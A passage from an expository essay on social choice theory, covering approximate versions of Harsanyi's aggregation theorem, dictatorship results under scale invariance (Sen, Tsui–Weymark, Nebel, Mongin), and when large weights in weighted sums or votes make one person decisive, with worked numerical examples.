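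The group's utility violates semistrong Pareto by at most ε exactly when it stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant) with no negative weights. If such a sum exists and everyone ranks x at least as high as y, the sum is at least as great at x as at y. The group's utility is at most ε/2 below the sum at x and at most ε/2 above it at y, so it can be at most ε lower at x than at y. For the converse, Nascimento uses a minimax theorem to find the weights. When the set of lotteries is compact and the utilities are continuous, as with finitely many options, he also shows that the distance from the group's utility to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation of semistrong Pareto.

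One of his examples has two people with opposed interests and three outcomes, A, B and C. The first person's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the second's are 0, 1 and 1. Suppose the group's utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1. Both people are indifferent between B and C, but the group prefers C by 0.1, which violates Pareto indifference. No weighted sum can match the group's utilities, because every weighted sum gives B and C the same total. If we give the first person a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 0.9, then add 0.05 to every total, the results are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Each is within 0.05 of the group's utility, which is half the size of the violation.

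If the group's utilities are 0, 0 and 1 instead, the violation is 1, equal to the range of the group's utility. The only approximation is then trivial, since a constant of ½ with no weight on anybody is just as close. In general, the result is informative only when ε is smaller than the range of the group's utility, in which case at least one weight must be positive. ε also depends on the unit of the group's utility, but not on the units of the members' utilities.

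In the theorem, an approximate version of strong Pareto is not enough to guarantee everyone a positive weight. Nascimento's version requires the shortfall to be strictly less than ε whenever nobody prefers y to x and someone strictly prefers x to y. He constructs a single-member case that meets this condition, but where only a weight of zero gives an approximation within ε/2. The case is extreme, because ε equals the full range of the group's utility. To guarantee positive weights, he strengthens the condition so that it also restricts sequences of lottery pairs that come arbitrarily close to a violation.

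## Why the sum reduces to one person when utility scales cannot be compared

A positive weight gives someone influence over the sum, but how much depends on the utility numbers it multiplies. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights and face two options, x and y. Ana's utility is 3 higher at x and Ben's is 2 higher at y, so the weighted sum is higher at x. We can express Ben's utility in units a tenth the size, like switching from centimeters to millimeters, without changing either person's preferences over options or lotteries. Ben's difference then becomes 20, and the sum is higher at y.

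If something makes Ben's original unit equal to Ana's, the first calculation is right and the second is wrong. Otherwise, there is no reason to prefer either calculation, and a natural requirement is scale invariance, which means that the group's ranking doesn't depend on the choice between them.

### Two positive weights contradict each other

Suppose a weighted linear rule gives Ana a positive weight a and Ben a positive weight b. Suppose also that Ana gains g from having option x instead of y, Ben loses l, and everyone else has the same utility either way. The weighted sum is then higher for x by a·g − b·l. If we multiply Ben's utilities by a positive number k, this difference becomes a·g − k·b·l, so the group prefers x when k is less than a·g/(b·l) and y when k is greater.

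Very unequal weights only change the value of k at which the group's ranking reverses. If Ana has weight 0.99 and gains 3 from choosing x over y, while Ben has weight 0.01 and loses 2, the group switches from x to y once k exceeds 148.5. For any pair of positive weights, some change of unit reverses the ranking.

Giving Ana a positive weight and Ben a negative one fails in the same way, as shown by two options that both people rank in the same order. So at most one weight can be nonzero. Weak Pareto requires a positive weight, so exactly one person has a positive weight and is a strong dictator.

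The argument uses a pair of options about which Ana and Ben disagree, because a change of unit cannot reverse the group's ranking of two options if they agree about them. A rule with universal domain has to cover profiles that contain such a disagreement. Changing the zero point of a person's scale does not affect the group's ranking. For example, adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities raises every total equally.

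We can compensate by dividing Ben's weight by 10 whenever we multiply his utilities by 10, but then a weight of 0.5 for Ben has no meaning until we know the unit of his utility. A weight of zero means the same thing in any unit, because zero divided by 10 is still zero. The units therefore affect how much Ben counts, but not whether he counts at all. A dictatorship by Ana doesn't depend on the units either, because if nobody else has any weight, dividing hers by 10 doesn't change the ranking.

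The repair also requires knowing that the unit has changed, and this information is missing when the rule's only input is a profile of numbers. The rule could calculate a unit from the profile, for instance by giving everyone the same range from worst option to best, but the ranking of two options would then depend on a third, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

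The rescaling argument applies to sums. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that any rule, whether or not it is a sum, has a dictator if it meets Arrow's conditions, restated for utility functions, and cardinal non-comparability. Cardinal non-comparability requires the group's ranking to stay the same when we multiply each person's utilities by a positive factor and add a constant, both of which can differ from person to person.

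Cardinal utilities contain more information than rankings. For example, they show that Ana's utility for the park is 60 percent of the way from her utility for the pool to her utility for the library, whatever the unit. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why this extra information doesn't help. Comparing one person's utility differences requires at least three options, but independence of irrelevant alternatives allows the group to consider only two at a time.

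With two options, only the order of Ana's utilities matters. Multiplying by 249.75 and subtracting 1,497.5 changes her utilities of 10 for the library and 6 for the park to 1,000 and 1, and the same method can produce any other two numbers in the same order. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use this observation in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* to prove that, for rankings of utility lists, cardinal non-comparability is equivalent to allowing any order-preserving change in each person's numbers, so Sen's theorem follows from Arrow's.

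The two-person case also has a short direct proof. Suppose the rule satisfies Pareto indifference as well, so that only the utility numbers matter, and let (1, −1) mean that Ana has utility 1 and Ben has utility −1.

1. By changing units, we can turn (1, −1) into any list that is positive for Ana and negative for Ben, while (0, 0) stays where it is. All these lists therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way.
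2. They can't all be as good as (0, 0). Otherwise (2, −1) and (1, −2) would be equally good, but weak Pareto ranks (2, −1) higher.
3. Suppose they are all better than (0, 0). By moving the zero points, we can put any other list in place of (0, 0). So whenever Ana and Ben have opposite preferences, the group sides with Ana.
4. If Ben is indifferent, the group still sides with Ana. For example, (1, 0) is better than (½, −1) by weak Pareto, and (½, −1) is better than (0, 0) by step 3.

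If the lists in step 2 are all worse than (0, 0), the same reasoning makes Ben the dictator. Either way, the conditions don't determine what happens when the dictator is indifferent. Blackorby and Bossert state a version with continuity, in which the dictator is a strong one. Continuity here means that small enough changes in utilities can't reverse a strict preference. They also note that anonymity and weak Pareto conflict with cardinal non-comparability even without continuity, because an anonymous rule can't have a dictator.

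The rules available to the group depend on what can be compared between people. If utility differences are comparable but levels are not, the group can use weighted sums again, as d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977, although Roberts notes that other information may still break ties between equal sums. If levels are comparable but differences are not, then under anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity, the group must always follow whoever occupies a certain position, such as the worst-off or second-best-off. Blackorby and Bossert call this a strong positional dictatorship. The person in that position can differ from one option to another.

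### Utilities derived from lotteries

Expected utilities come from choices that show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, so using them might seem to avoid dictatorship. Sen's theorem alone doesn't rule this out. Its universal domain includes every possible utility function, while a rule for people with expected utility preferences has to handle fewer profiles and so might have avoided dictatorship.

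Mongin closes this gap with Proposition 3, which applies in the same setting as his version of Harsanyi's theorem for many profiles. If a rule satisfies strong Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and cardinal non-comparability, it has a dictator.

Mongin's proof combines his Proposition 2 with the rescaling argument. Under cardinal non-comparability, the group's preferences stay the same when each person's unit and zero point change separately. They therefore also stay the same when all the units change by a common factor and the zero points change separately. This weaker invariance is equivalent to the independence axiom for lotteries, so the group satisfies that axiom even though Mongin didn't assume it. Proposition 2 then supplies weights, none negative and at least one positive, such that the group prefers whichever lottery has the larger weighted sum of utilities. If two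 weights were positive, changing one person's unit would reverse some of these preferences, which cardinal non-comparability rules out. Only one person can therefore have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

Strong Pareto prevents this dictator from being a strong one, but lexical dictatorships meet all the conditions. If we add continuity, no rule meets them all, because everyone must then have a positive weight and scale invariance allows only one person to have one.

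A person's choices between lotteries show how large one of their gains is relative to their other gains. Ana is indifferent between the park and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the library and a 40 percent chance of the pool. Ben is indifferent between the park and a lottery with a 75 percent chance of the pool and a 25 percent chance of the library. These percentages don't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility, but they also don't show whether replacing the pool with the library would benefit Ana more than it would harm Ben.

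Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with this result because its weights apply to utility functions whose units are already fixed. Mongin describes two ways to avoid the dictator. One is to weaken the invariance condition, so that the ranking must stay the same only when everyone's unit changes by the same factor. The other is to drop invariance altogether and require the group to have expected utility preferences. Given the equivalence used in the proof, both make differences in Ana's utility comparable with differences in Ben's.

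Mongin also argues that, among the invariance conditions theorists usually consider, the common change of unit is the strongest that a weighted sum with several positive weights can satisfy. The next stronger condition, cardinal non-comparability, leads to a dictator.

### A natural zero is not enough

The short proof of Sen's theorem relied on moving the zero points. On some views of well-being, the zero point has a fixed meaning. It might represent an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Only the unit is then arbitrary, as with length and mass, so utility has a ratio scale. Scale invariance still applies, but the group's ranking no longer has to stay the same when the zero points change. This requirement is weaker, so we might expect more rules to satisfy it.

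Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997 that if a ranking of all utility lists, positive and negative, satisfies weak Pareto, continuity and scale invariance, then it has a strong dictator. Their proof involves solving functional equations, and Bossert and Weymark described it as "long and difficult". Nebel found a simpler proof, which compares each list with the list of zeros and then extends the result to all other comparisons. For two people, Nebel's proof goes as follows.

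1. As before, changes of unit turn (1, −1) into every list that is positive for Ana and negative for Ben. These lists are either all better or all worse than (0, 0). The same is true of the lists that are negative for Ana and positive for Ben.
2. Suppose that both kinds of list are worse than (0, 0). Then (0, −1) is also worse than (0, 0), because weak Pareto ranks it below (1, −½). Similarly, every list with a zero for one person and a negative number for the other is worse than (0, 0). By continuity, lists close enough to (0, 0) are better than (0, −1). Say that (−0.1, 0) is close enough. By continuity again, some list even closer to (0, 0), say (0, −0.01), is better than (−0.1, 0).
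3. Now multiply Ben's utilities by 0.01. This turns (0, −1) into (0, −0.01) and leaves (−0.1, 0) unchanged. Since (−0.1, 0) was better than (0, −1), it must also be better than (0, −0.01), which contradicts step 2.
4. With the signs reversed, the same argument shows that the two kinds of list can't both be better than (0, 0). So one kind is better and the other is worse. Suppose that (1, −1) is better and (−1, 1) is worse. By weak Pareto, every list that is positive for Ana is then better than (0, 0), and every list that is negative for her is worse. By continuity, every list with a zero for Ana is exactly as good as (0, 0).

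Ana therefore decides every comparison with (0, 0). It remains to show that she decides all the others.

5. Compare (2, 0) with (1, 0). Weak Pareto and continuity imply that (2, 0) is at least as good. If the two were equally good, halving Ana's utilities would make (1, 0) as good as (½, 0), then (½, 0) as good as (¼, 0), and so on. By continuity, (2, 0) would be as good as (0, 0), which contradicts step 4. So (2, 0) is better than (1, 0).
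6. Suppose that a large loss for Ben could change this, so that (2, −50) was no better than (1, 0). We could then express Ben's utility in larger and larger units, so that −50 became −0.05, −0.00005 and so on, while (1, 0) stayed the same. By continuity, (2, 0) would be no better than (1, 0), which contradicts step 5. In the same way, (½, 50) is worse than (1, 0), however much Ben gains.
7. So any list that gives Ana more than 1 is better than (1, 0), and any list that gives her less is worse. By continuity, every list that gives her exactly 1 is as good as (1, 0).

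The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1, including negative ones. The group prefers whatever Ana prefers and is indifferent whenever she is, so Ben's utilities have no effect, even as a tiebreaker.

### Weighted products when all utilities are positive

Nebel's proof depends on lists that contain zeros and negative numbers. If every utility is positive, many of its steps are unavailable, and there are rules that satisfy all three conditions without a dictator. They multiply utilities instead of adding them, and the weights are exponents. With weights a and b, the group ranks options by

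u₁(x)ᵃ × u₂(x)ᵇ.

Ana's utilities for the library and the park are 10 and 6, and Ben's are 2 and 8. If we multiply Ben's utilities by a positive number k, the product for every option is multiplied by the same factor, kᵇ, where b is the exponent on Ben's utility, so the ranking stays the same.

| Exponents (Ana, Ben) | Ben's utilities | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | original | 20 | 48 |
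| (1, 1) | multiplied by 3 | 60 | 144 |
| (3, 1) | original | 2,000 | 1,728 |
| (3, 1) | multiplied by 3 | 6,000 | 5,184 |

The park wins with equal exponents and the library wins if Ana's exponent is three times Ben's, whatever the unit. Unlike the weights in a sum, these exponents mean the same thing in any unit, because they apply to proportional changes. With exponents of 3 and 1, doubling Ana's utility multiplies the product by 8, which offsets cutting Ben's utility to an eighth.

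The logarithm of the weighted product is a weighted sum, a·log u₁(x) + b·log u₂(x). Multiplying Ben's utilities by k adds the constant b·log k to this sum for every option, so changing his unit only shifts the zero point of his log utilities and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. For positive utilities, weighted products are the only continuous rules that satisfy weak Pareto and scale invariance. They include dictatorships, in which all exponents but one are zero. Requiring anonymity makes the exponents equal.

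With a weighted product, however, the zero point matters. If we add 10 to Ben's utilities, they become 12 and 18, and with equal exponents the library wins by 120 to 108. Weighted products therefore make sense only if utility has a natural zero and every option leaves everyone above it. If one person's utility is zero, the product is zero regardless of what the other person receives. If utilities are negative, the formula fails, because the product is 6 for (−2, −3) and 1 for (1, 1), although both people prefer (1, 1).

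### A change of unit or a change in welfare

The usual argument for scale invariance assumes that people's utilities are not comparable. Two profiles that differ only in their units then contain the same information, so the group should rank the options the same way in both. Sen pointed out a problem with this argument in 1977. If everyone's utilities double, the unit may have halved, or everyone may be twice as well off. It is reasonable to ignore a change of unit, but a real increase in welfare might matter to the group's ranking. A rule that takes only numbers as inputs has to treat the two cases alike.

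Invariance requirements restrict a rule substantially even if utilities are fully comparable. Roberts considers a rule whose ranking must stay the same when everyone's unit and zero point change in the same way. If this rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, it must also rank (10, 10) as equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18). So it can't become more averse to inequality as the gap between people grows.

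In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) develop Sen's objection with an example. A group wants everyone to reach a minimum welfare level of 25 in the original unit. If both options give everyone at least the minimum, the group compares the sums of utilities. Otherwise, it prefers the option in which the worst-off member has more welfare. The numbers could be life expectancies, measured first in years and then in half-years.

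| Case | Utilities at x | Utilities at y | Minimum | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare, original unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x |
| Half the welfare, original unit | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y |
| Half the welfare, half the unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y |

When welfare falls by half, one person drops below the minimum at x, so the group switches to y. Restating the halved welfare in half-years shouldn't change this ranking, but it doubles the numbers, making them the same as in the original case, where the group preferred x. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as applied to utilities, requires the same ranking for the same numbers, so it rules out this policy.

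Morreau and Weymark respond by making the scales part of the rule's input. Pareto indifference and independence then apply only to comparisons on the same scales, and the invariance condition only translates a ranking from one set of scales to another. For one set of scales, the group can choose any ranking that meets its other conditions. This makes the repair described earlier available again for a weighted sum. A group can use the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and switch to (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) when Ben's unit shrinks to a third. The ranking stays the same, and nobody is a dictator. This does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because the interpretation of the numbers provides information that the preferences lack.

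Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and replaces utility numbers with amounts of well-being, which stand to utilities as lengths stand to numbers of meters. Each person can have a separate set of amounts that can't be compared with anyone else's. Nebel argues that Arrow's result doesn't follow even if we can only say which of a person's own amounts are greater. His counterexample, based on an earlier rule by Christian List, sets a threshold for each person. It ranks options by how many people they put above their thresholds and breaks ties with a lexical dictatorship.

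Suppose each of the three neighbors has a threshold at the level of well-being that a utility of 5 represents in the original units. The library puts only Ana above her threshold, since Cal is exactly at his. The park puts Ana and Ben above theirs, and the pool puts Ben and Cal above theirs. If Ana comes first in the tie-breaking order, the group ranks the park first, the pool second and the library last. Ana prefers the library to both, so she is not a dictator. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 3, the number for his threshold rises from 5 to 15, but the ranking stays the same.

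Nebel uses an analogy to answer the objection that the thresholds depend on an implicit comparison between people. We can single out the boiling point of water among temperatures and the kilogram among masses, then count how many objects exceed the relevant threshold, without committing ourselves to the claim that one object is hotter than another is heavy.

The law of exponential decay contains a constant, such as one second, that determines how fast something decays. Its numerical value depends on whether we measure time in seconds or minutes, but the law is still meaningful and does not imply that nature has a preferred unit of time. Nebel uses this comparison to defend rules that contain a fixed amount of well-being. The weights in a sum can work the same way. Ben's weight would be a rate of exchange between his well-being and Ana's, and its numerical value would change with the units,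 as a price per kilogram differs from a price per pound.

The objection succeeds against the claim that scale invariance follows from non-comparability alone. How much it helps a weighted sum depends on what the utilities represent. If they represent only preferences, as in Mongin's setting, larger numbers describe no real change, and the rescaling argument still holds. If they represent amounts of well-being, a weighted sum can avoid the collapse, but somebody has to justify the rate of exchange. Nebel allows that a threshold might be a brute fact about which distributions are better. He also grants that the invariance conditions follow from a more general principle with some appeal, and that a theory satisfying this principle is preferable, other things being equal. But he thinks one can reasonably reject the principle.

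### Deriving scale invariance from rankings

Arrow explained in an interview why he was not a utilitarian: "I have nowhere those utilities come from." In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel responds to this complaint by constructing utilities from rankings. He uses the method by which we measure length, where two rods placed end to end have a length equal to the sum of their lengths. Nebel supposes that options can also be combined, for example when a town buys bundles of public goods or when one period of history follows another.

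If a person's ranking of the combinations meets certain axioms, it can be represented by a utility function that adds up the utilities of each combination's parts. The main axiom is that adding the same thing to two options doesn't change which is better. Another is that no option is infinitely better than any other. The utility function is unique except for its unit. For instance, if Ana finds three benches as good as five streetlights, a bench is worth 5/3 as much to her as a streetlight, whatever the unit.

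Nebel's rules take a profile of such rankings as input. He replaces Arrow's independence condition with a weaker one, under which the group's ranking of x and y may also depend on how the members rank combinations of x and y. A comparison of benches with streetlights can therefore depend on the ratio 5/3. Together with Pareto indifference, this condition implies that the group ranks options by their lists of utilities. Scale invariance then follows without being assumed, because two profiles of utilities that differ only in units represent the same profile of rankings. Someone who thinks that real increases in welfare should matter can still object, but has to object to the use of rankings as inputs.

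These conditions don't imply a dictator. One rule that satisfies them, along with strong Pareto, sorts the utility lists of two people by their signs. From best to worst, the order is:

(+, +), (+, 0), (0, +), (0, 0), (−, +), (+, −), (0, −), (−, 0), (−, −).

If two lists give each person utilities of the same sign, the rule ranks them by a product in which each negative utility is replaced by the reciprocal of its absolute value. Ana is not a dictator, because the rule ranks (−1, 1) above (1, −1) even though she prefers the second. Ben is not a dictator either, because it ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1) and he prefers (0, 1).

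Tsui and Weymark's theorem implies that the rule can't be continuous. It ranks (1, 0.001) above (1,000, 0), so moving Ben slightly above zero outweighs an enormous gain for Ana. Nebel doesn't regard this as a decisive defect. The usual argument for continuity is that small measurement errors shouldn't have large effects. He replies that such errors affect what we know about the ranking, not which options are better.

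The rule also violates anonymity, since it treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) differently. Nebel proves that every rule in this framework that satisfies strong Pareto violates anonymity. Suppose one such rule were anonymous. It would rank (2, 0) and (0, 2) as equally good, and (0, 2) above (0, 1) by strong Pareto, so (2, 0) would be better than (0, 1). Halving Ana's utilities and doubling Ben's can't change the ranking, so (1, 0) would also be better than (0, 2). But (0, 2) is as good as (2, 0), which is better than (1, 0) by strong Pareto, so the rule would contradict itself.

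There is again a dictator if the group's own ranking must satisfy the axioms for combining options. Nebel motivates this requirement by considering successive periods of history. Once a period has passed, a choice between two futures shouldn't depend on what happened during it, except through its effects on people now or later. He considers it an open question whether the axioms apply to groups, partly because the answer depends on what the options are.

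With this requirement and weak Pareto, the group has a utility function that adds up across combinations and must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights. The rescaling argument then shows that only one weight can be positive, so the rule is a strong dictatorship. For example, if the weights were 0.7 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, (1, 0) would be better than (0, 1). If Ben's utilities were then multiplied by 3, (1, 0) would still have to be better than (0, 3), but the weighted sums are 0.7 and 0.9, which makes (0, 3) better. This time the proof assumes neither continuity nor scale invariance.

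Nebel concludes that rankings contain too little information to resolve conflicts of interest, even when they are rich enough to yield utilities that can be added. He then allows comparisons between people, so that a profile also includes whether Ana is better off with one option than Ben is with another. Units can no longer vary separately, because changing Ben's alone would alter these comparisons. Weak Pareto, anonymity, the corresponding independence condition and the axioms for combining options are then consistent, and only the classical utilitarian sum, which gives everyone the same weight, satisfies them all.

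## When a large weight is enough to decide every choice

If people's utilities are comparable, a weighted sum can give everyone a positive weight, but one person may still decide every choice. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.7, Ben 0.2 and Cal 0.1, and everyone's utilities run from 0 for the worst building to 1 for the best. Ana's utilities are evenly spaced, while Ben and Cal care only about getting the park.

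| | Weight | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0 |

The library beats the park, although Ana's preference is half as strong as Ben's and Cal's. Her gain of ½ counts for 0.7 × ½ = 0.35, and their losses of 1 count for 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Ben and Cal can't oppose her more strongly than this, because nobody's utilities differ by more than 1. Ana's utilities for any two buildings differ by at least ½, so she wins every comparison whatever Ben and Cal prefer, which makes her a dictator on this set of options.

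### How large the weight has to be

Suppose the weights add up to 1 and one person has weight w. Let g be the smallest gap between that person's utilities for two options, leaving out ties. Whenever the person prefers x to y, their preference adds at least w·g to the difference between the weighted sums. The others have a total weight of 1 − w, and each loses at most 1, so they subtract at most 1 − w. The person is therefore a dictator on the set if

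w·g > 1 − w, which is the same as w > 1/(1 + g).

If the others can have any utilities between 0 and 1, the condition is also necessary. Suppose that, of the two options with the smallest gap, everyone else gives 0 to the one this person prefers and 1 to the other. If w·g is less than 1 − w, the group overrules the person, and if they are equal, the options tie. This holds however the remaining weight is divided among the others.

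With m evenly spaced options, the smallest gap is 1/(m − 1), and the threshold becomes (m − 1)/m.

| Number of options | Smallest gap | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 9/10 |

Adding an option can therefore end a dictatorship. If the town also considers leaving the site empty, and Ana's utilities become 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, her smallest gap is only about 0.23 after weighting, while the weighted opposition can reach 0.3.

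For anyone who ranks m options without ties, the threshold is lowest when the utilities are evenly spaced, because the m − 1 gaps between neighboring options add up to 1 and the smallest can't exceed their average. Ana's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 in the original profile become 1, 0.6 and 0 on the new scale. Her smallest gap is 0.4, so she would need more than about 71 percent of the weight. Ben's utilities become 0, 0.75 and 1. His smallest gap is 0.25, so he would need more than 80 percent.

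Calculating these thresholds requires knowing the gaps in advance. If Ana's utility for the park could be anything between 0 and 1, it might be 0.999, in which case she would need more than 99.9 percent of the weight to be sure of getting the library. No weight below 1 is enough for every possible utility function.

### Weighted Borda counts

The Borda count fixes the gaps by giving evenly spaced scores to the options in each voter's ranking. Its weighted version multiplies those scores by the voter's number of votes. *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017) studies committees that choose a single winner by this and other methods. In one of its examples, three members have 5, 2 and 1 votes and score three options 2, 1 and 0. The largest member ranks the options a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Option b wins by 11 points to 10, although the largest member holds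 62.5 percent of the votes. If that member had 7 votes, option a would win by 14 to 13, and the shares would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as in Ana's case.

A voter may need less weight to make their favorite option win than to decide the whole ranking. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021), in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*, consider scores of 1 for a voter's first choice, s for the second and 0 for the third. A voter's first choice leads their second by 1 − s, so a voter with a share w of the total weight can always make their first choice win if w(1 − s) > 1 − w, which means w > 1/(2 − s). If s is 0, the rule is plurality voting, and more than half the votes are enough. Kurz and colleagues note that plurality voting with votes of 5, 1, 1 and 1 is the same rule as dictatorship by the first voter. Under the Borda count, s is ½, and that voter's favorite can lose by 5.5 to 5. As s approaches 1, so does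 the required weight.

We can compare plurality voting with the Borda count by drawing every division of weight among three people as a point in a triangle, as Kurz and colleagues do. Under plurality voting, a person with more than half the weight can dictate the winner, and divisions that give someone that much fill three quarters of the triangle. Under the Borda count, a person needs more than two thirds, and those divisions fill one third of the triangle. If every division were equally likely, these fractions would be the probabilities that someone could dictate the winner.

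### Weights that work like digits

Limits on the possible utilities also allow lexical dictatorships. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each score the buildings with a whole number from 0 to 9, and their weights are 100, 10 and 1. If they give the library 7, 3 and 5 and the park 7, 2 and 9, the totals are 735 and 729 respectively.

The three digits of each total are Ana's, Ben's and Cal's scores, in that order. To find the larger of two totals, we compare the first digits, then the second digits if the first are equal, and then the third if the second are also equal. The weighted sum is therefore a lexical dictatorship with the order Ana, Ben, Cal. Everyone has a positive weight, so the rule satisfies strong Pareto. Ana's share of the weight is 100/111, or about 90.1 percent, just above the threshold of nine tenths for ten evenly spaced options.

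Ana's larger weight no longer decides every choice if scores can include decimals. If she gives the library 7.1 and the park 7, the library gets a 10-point lead from her scores. Ben can overturn that lead because he can add up to 90 points to the park's total.

### Lotteries between the options

Lotteries have the same effect as decimals because they create smaller differences than any between the options. For example, the weights might again be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with Ben and Cal caring only about the park. The choice is between the park and a lottery that gives a 60 percent chance of the library and a 40 percent chance of the pool.

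| | Lottery | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Ana prefers the lottery by 0.1, which counts for 0.07 after weighting. Ben and Cal each prefer the park by 1, which together counts for 0.3, so the group chooses the park. Ana prefers the lottery whenever the chance of the library is above 50 percent, but the group prefers it only when that chance is above about 93 percent. Ana therefore decides every choice between buildings, but the group overrules her on many choices between lotteries over the same buildings.

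A larger weight narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.99 and Ben 0.01, and each gets utility 1 from having a banana and none from the other having one. For a choice between a 1 percent chance of a banana for Ana and a certain banana for Ben, the weighted sums are 0.0099 and 0.01, so Ben gets his banana.

The general argument assumes independent prospects. There are then two lotteries, p and q, that matter only to Ana, and she prefers p. Two others, r and s, matter only to Ben, and he prefers r. Now compare two mixtures:

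- p with probability ε and s with probability 1 − ε;
- q with probability ε and r with probability 1 − ε.

Ana prefers the first mixture and Ben the second, while everyone else is indifferent. As ε shrinks, Ana's gain from the first mixture approaches zero, but Ben's loss doesn't. If Ben has any positive weight, the group prefers the second mixture once ε is small enough. The same argument applies to anyone else with a positive weight. So if utilities can vary independently over lotteries, Ana is a dictator only if everyone else's weight is zero.

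The lotteries have to include arbitrarily small differences in probability. If the town could use only whole percentages, Ana's expected utilities would be multiples of 1/200, because her utilities are 1, ½ and 0. A weight above 200/201, or about 99.5 percent, would then let her decide every comparison of lotteries too.

### Groups that win when they agree

The condition for a dictator extends to groups. Suppose a group has total weight W and all its members prefer x to y. Each member adds at least their weight times their smallest gap to x's lead over y, and the outsiders subtract at most 1 − W. If the sum of these minimum contributions exceeds 1 − W, the group gets its way on the set of options whenever its members agree. With m evenly spaced options, every member has the same gap and the condition becomes W > (m − 1)/m, the same threshold as for one person.

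Suppose the weights are 0.4 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and 0.3 for Cal, and each has utilities of 0, ½ and 1 for the three buildings in some order. Ana and Ben have a joint weight of 0.7, so they win whenever they agree. When they disagree, Cal's preference can decide the outcome. For example, if Ana prefers the library to the park by ½, and Ben and Cal each prefer the park by ½, the park wins by 0.3 to 0.2. Ana therefore has no veto, so she and Ben aren't an oligarchy in Gibbard's sense.

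A veto requires almost as much weight as a dictatorship. To stop the group from strictly preferring y to x, a person who prefers x needs enough weight for their smallest gap between options to count at least as much as everyone else's strongest opposition. With m evenly spaced options, that weight is at least (m − 1)/m, which only one person can have when m is three or more. With two options, two people who each have exactly half the weight both have a veto, and the group is indifferent whenever they disagree.

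Lotteries weaken groups in the same way as individuals. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a weight of 0.45 and Cal has 0.1. A change that gives Ana and Ben 0.1 each and takes 1 from Cal produces a weighted gain of 0.09 and a weighted loss of 0.1. The change is therefore rejected, although Ana and Ben together hold nine tenths of the weight. Under independent prospects, if a group gets its way in every comparison of lotteries on which its members agree, it must be a ruling group, with no weight outside it.

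### Osamu Mori's theorems on dictatorship

These thresholds all come from simple arithmetic. Osamu Mori (2003), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and Dictatorship*, instead uses Pareto conditions to examine which versions of Harsanyi's theorem allow a dictator. He defines a dictator as someone whose preference society follows even when everyone else strictly prefers the opposite. A dictatorial group has the same power over the people outside it.

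Under his main condition, quasi-strong Pareto, the group strictly prefers x to y if someone does and nobody prefers y to x. This is the second half of strong Pareto. d'Aspremont and Mongin, who call a version of this condition strict Pareto, point out that it is equivalent to strong Pareto when combined with Pareto indifference.

Quasi-strong Pareto doesn't directly cover cases where everyone is indifferent, but under expected utility it usually implies that the group must be indifferent too. Suppose everyone is indifferent between p and q, yet the group prefers q, and that for some other pair of lotteries, r is better than s for Ana and no worse for anyone else. Now mix a small probability of r into p, and the same probability of s into q. Ana prefers the first mixture and nobody prefers the second, so quasi-strong Pareto requires the group to prefer the first. But if the added probability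 is small enough, the group still prefers the second, which is a contradiction. So Pareto indifference follows whenever such a pair exists. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, there is no such pair, and quasi-strong Pareto places no restriction on the group.

Osamu Mori concludes that society's utility function may be dictatorial under Pareto indifference, weak preference Pareto (the first half of strong Pareto) or weak Pareto. Mori also concludes that it can't be dictatorial if everyone's utilities are "individualistic" and society satisfies quasi-strong Pareto.

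Weights of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben and Cal satisfy all three conditions, so they illustrate the first conclusion. Weights of ½ for Ana, ½ for Ben and 0 for Cal also satisfy the conditions, and they make Ana and Ben a dictatorial group.

The second conclusion has a short derivation if "individualistic" means that each person cares about something that leaves everyone else indifferent, like the bananas in the earlier example. Independent prospects then holds, so quasi-strong Pareto gives everyone a positive weight in the same way as strong Pareto did. The argument with mixed lotteries then rules out a dictator or a dictatorial group smaller than the whole society. (This is not necessarily how Osamu Mori proves his theorem.)

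Without individualistic utilities, quasi-strong Pareto doesn't rule out a dictator. In the original profile, the weights 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2 satisfy strong Pareto but reproduce Ana's preferences exactly, so she is a dictator even over lotteries.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't need the assumption of individualistic utilities. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves the theorem without requiring that people care only about themselves. The assumption is therefore a substantial addition to the theorem.

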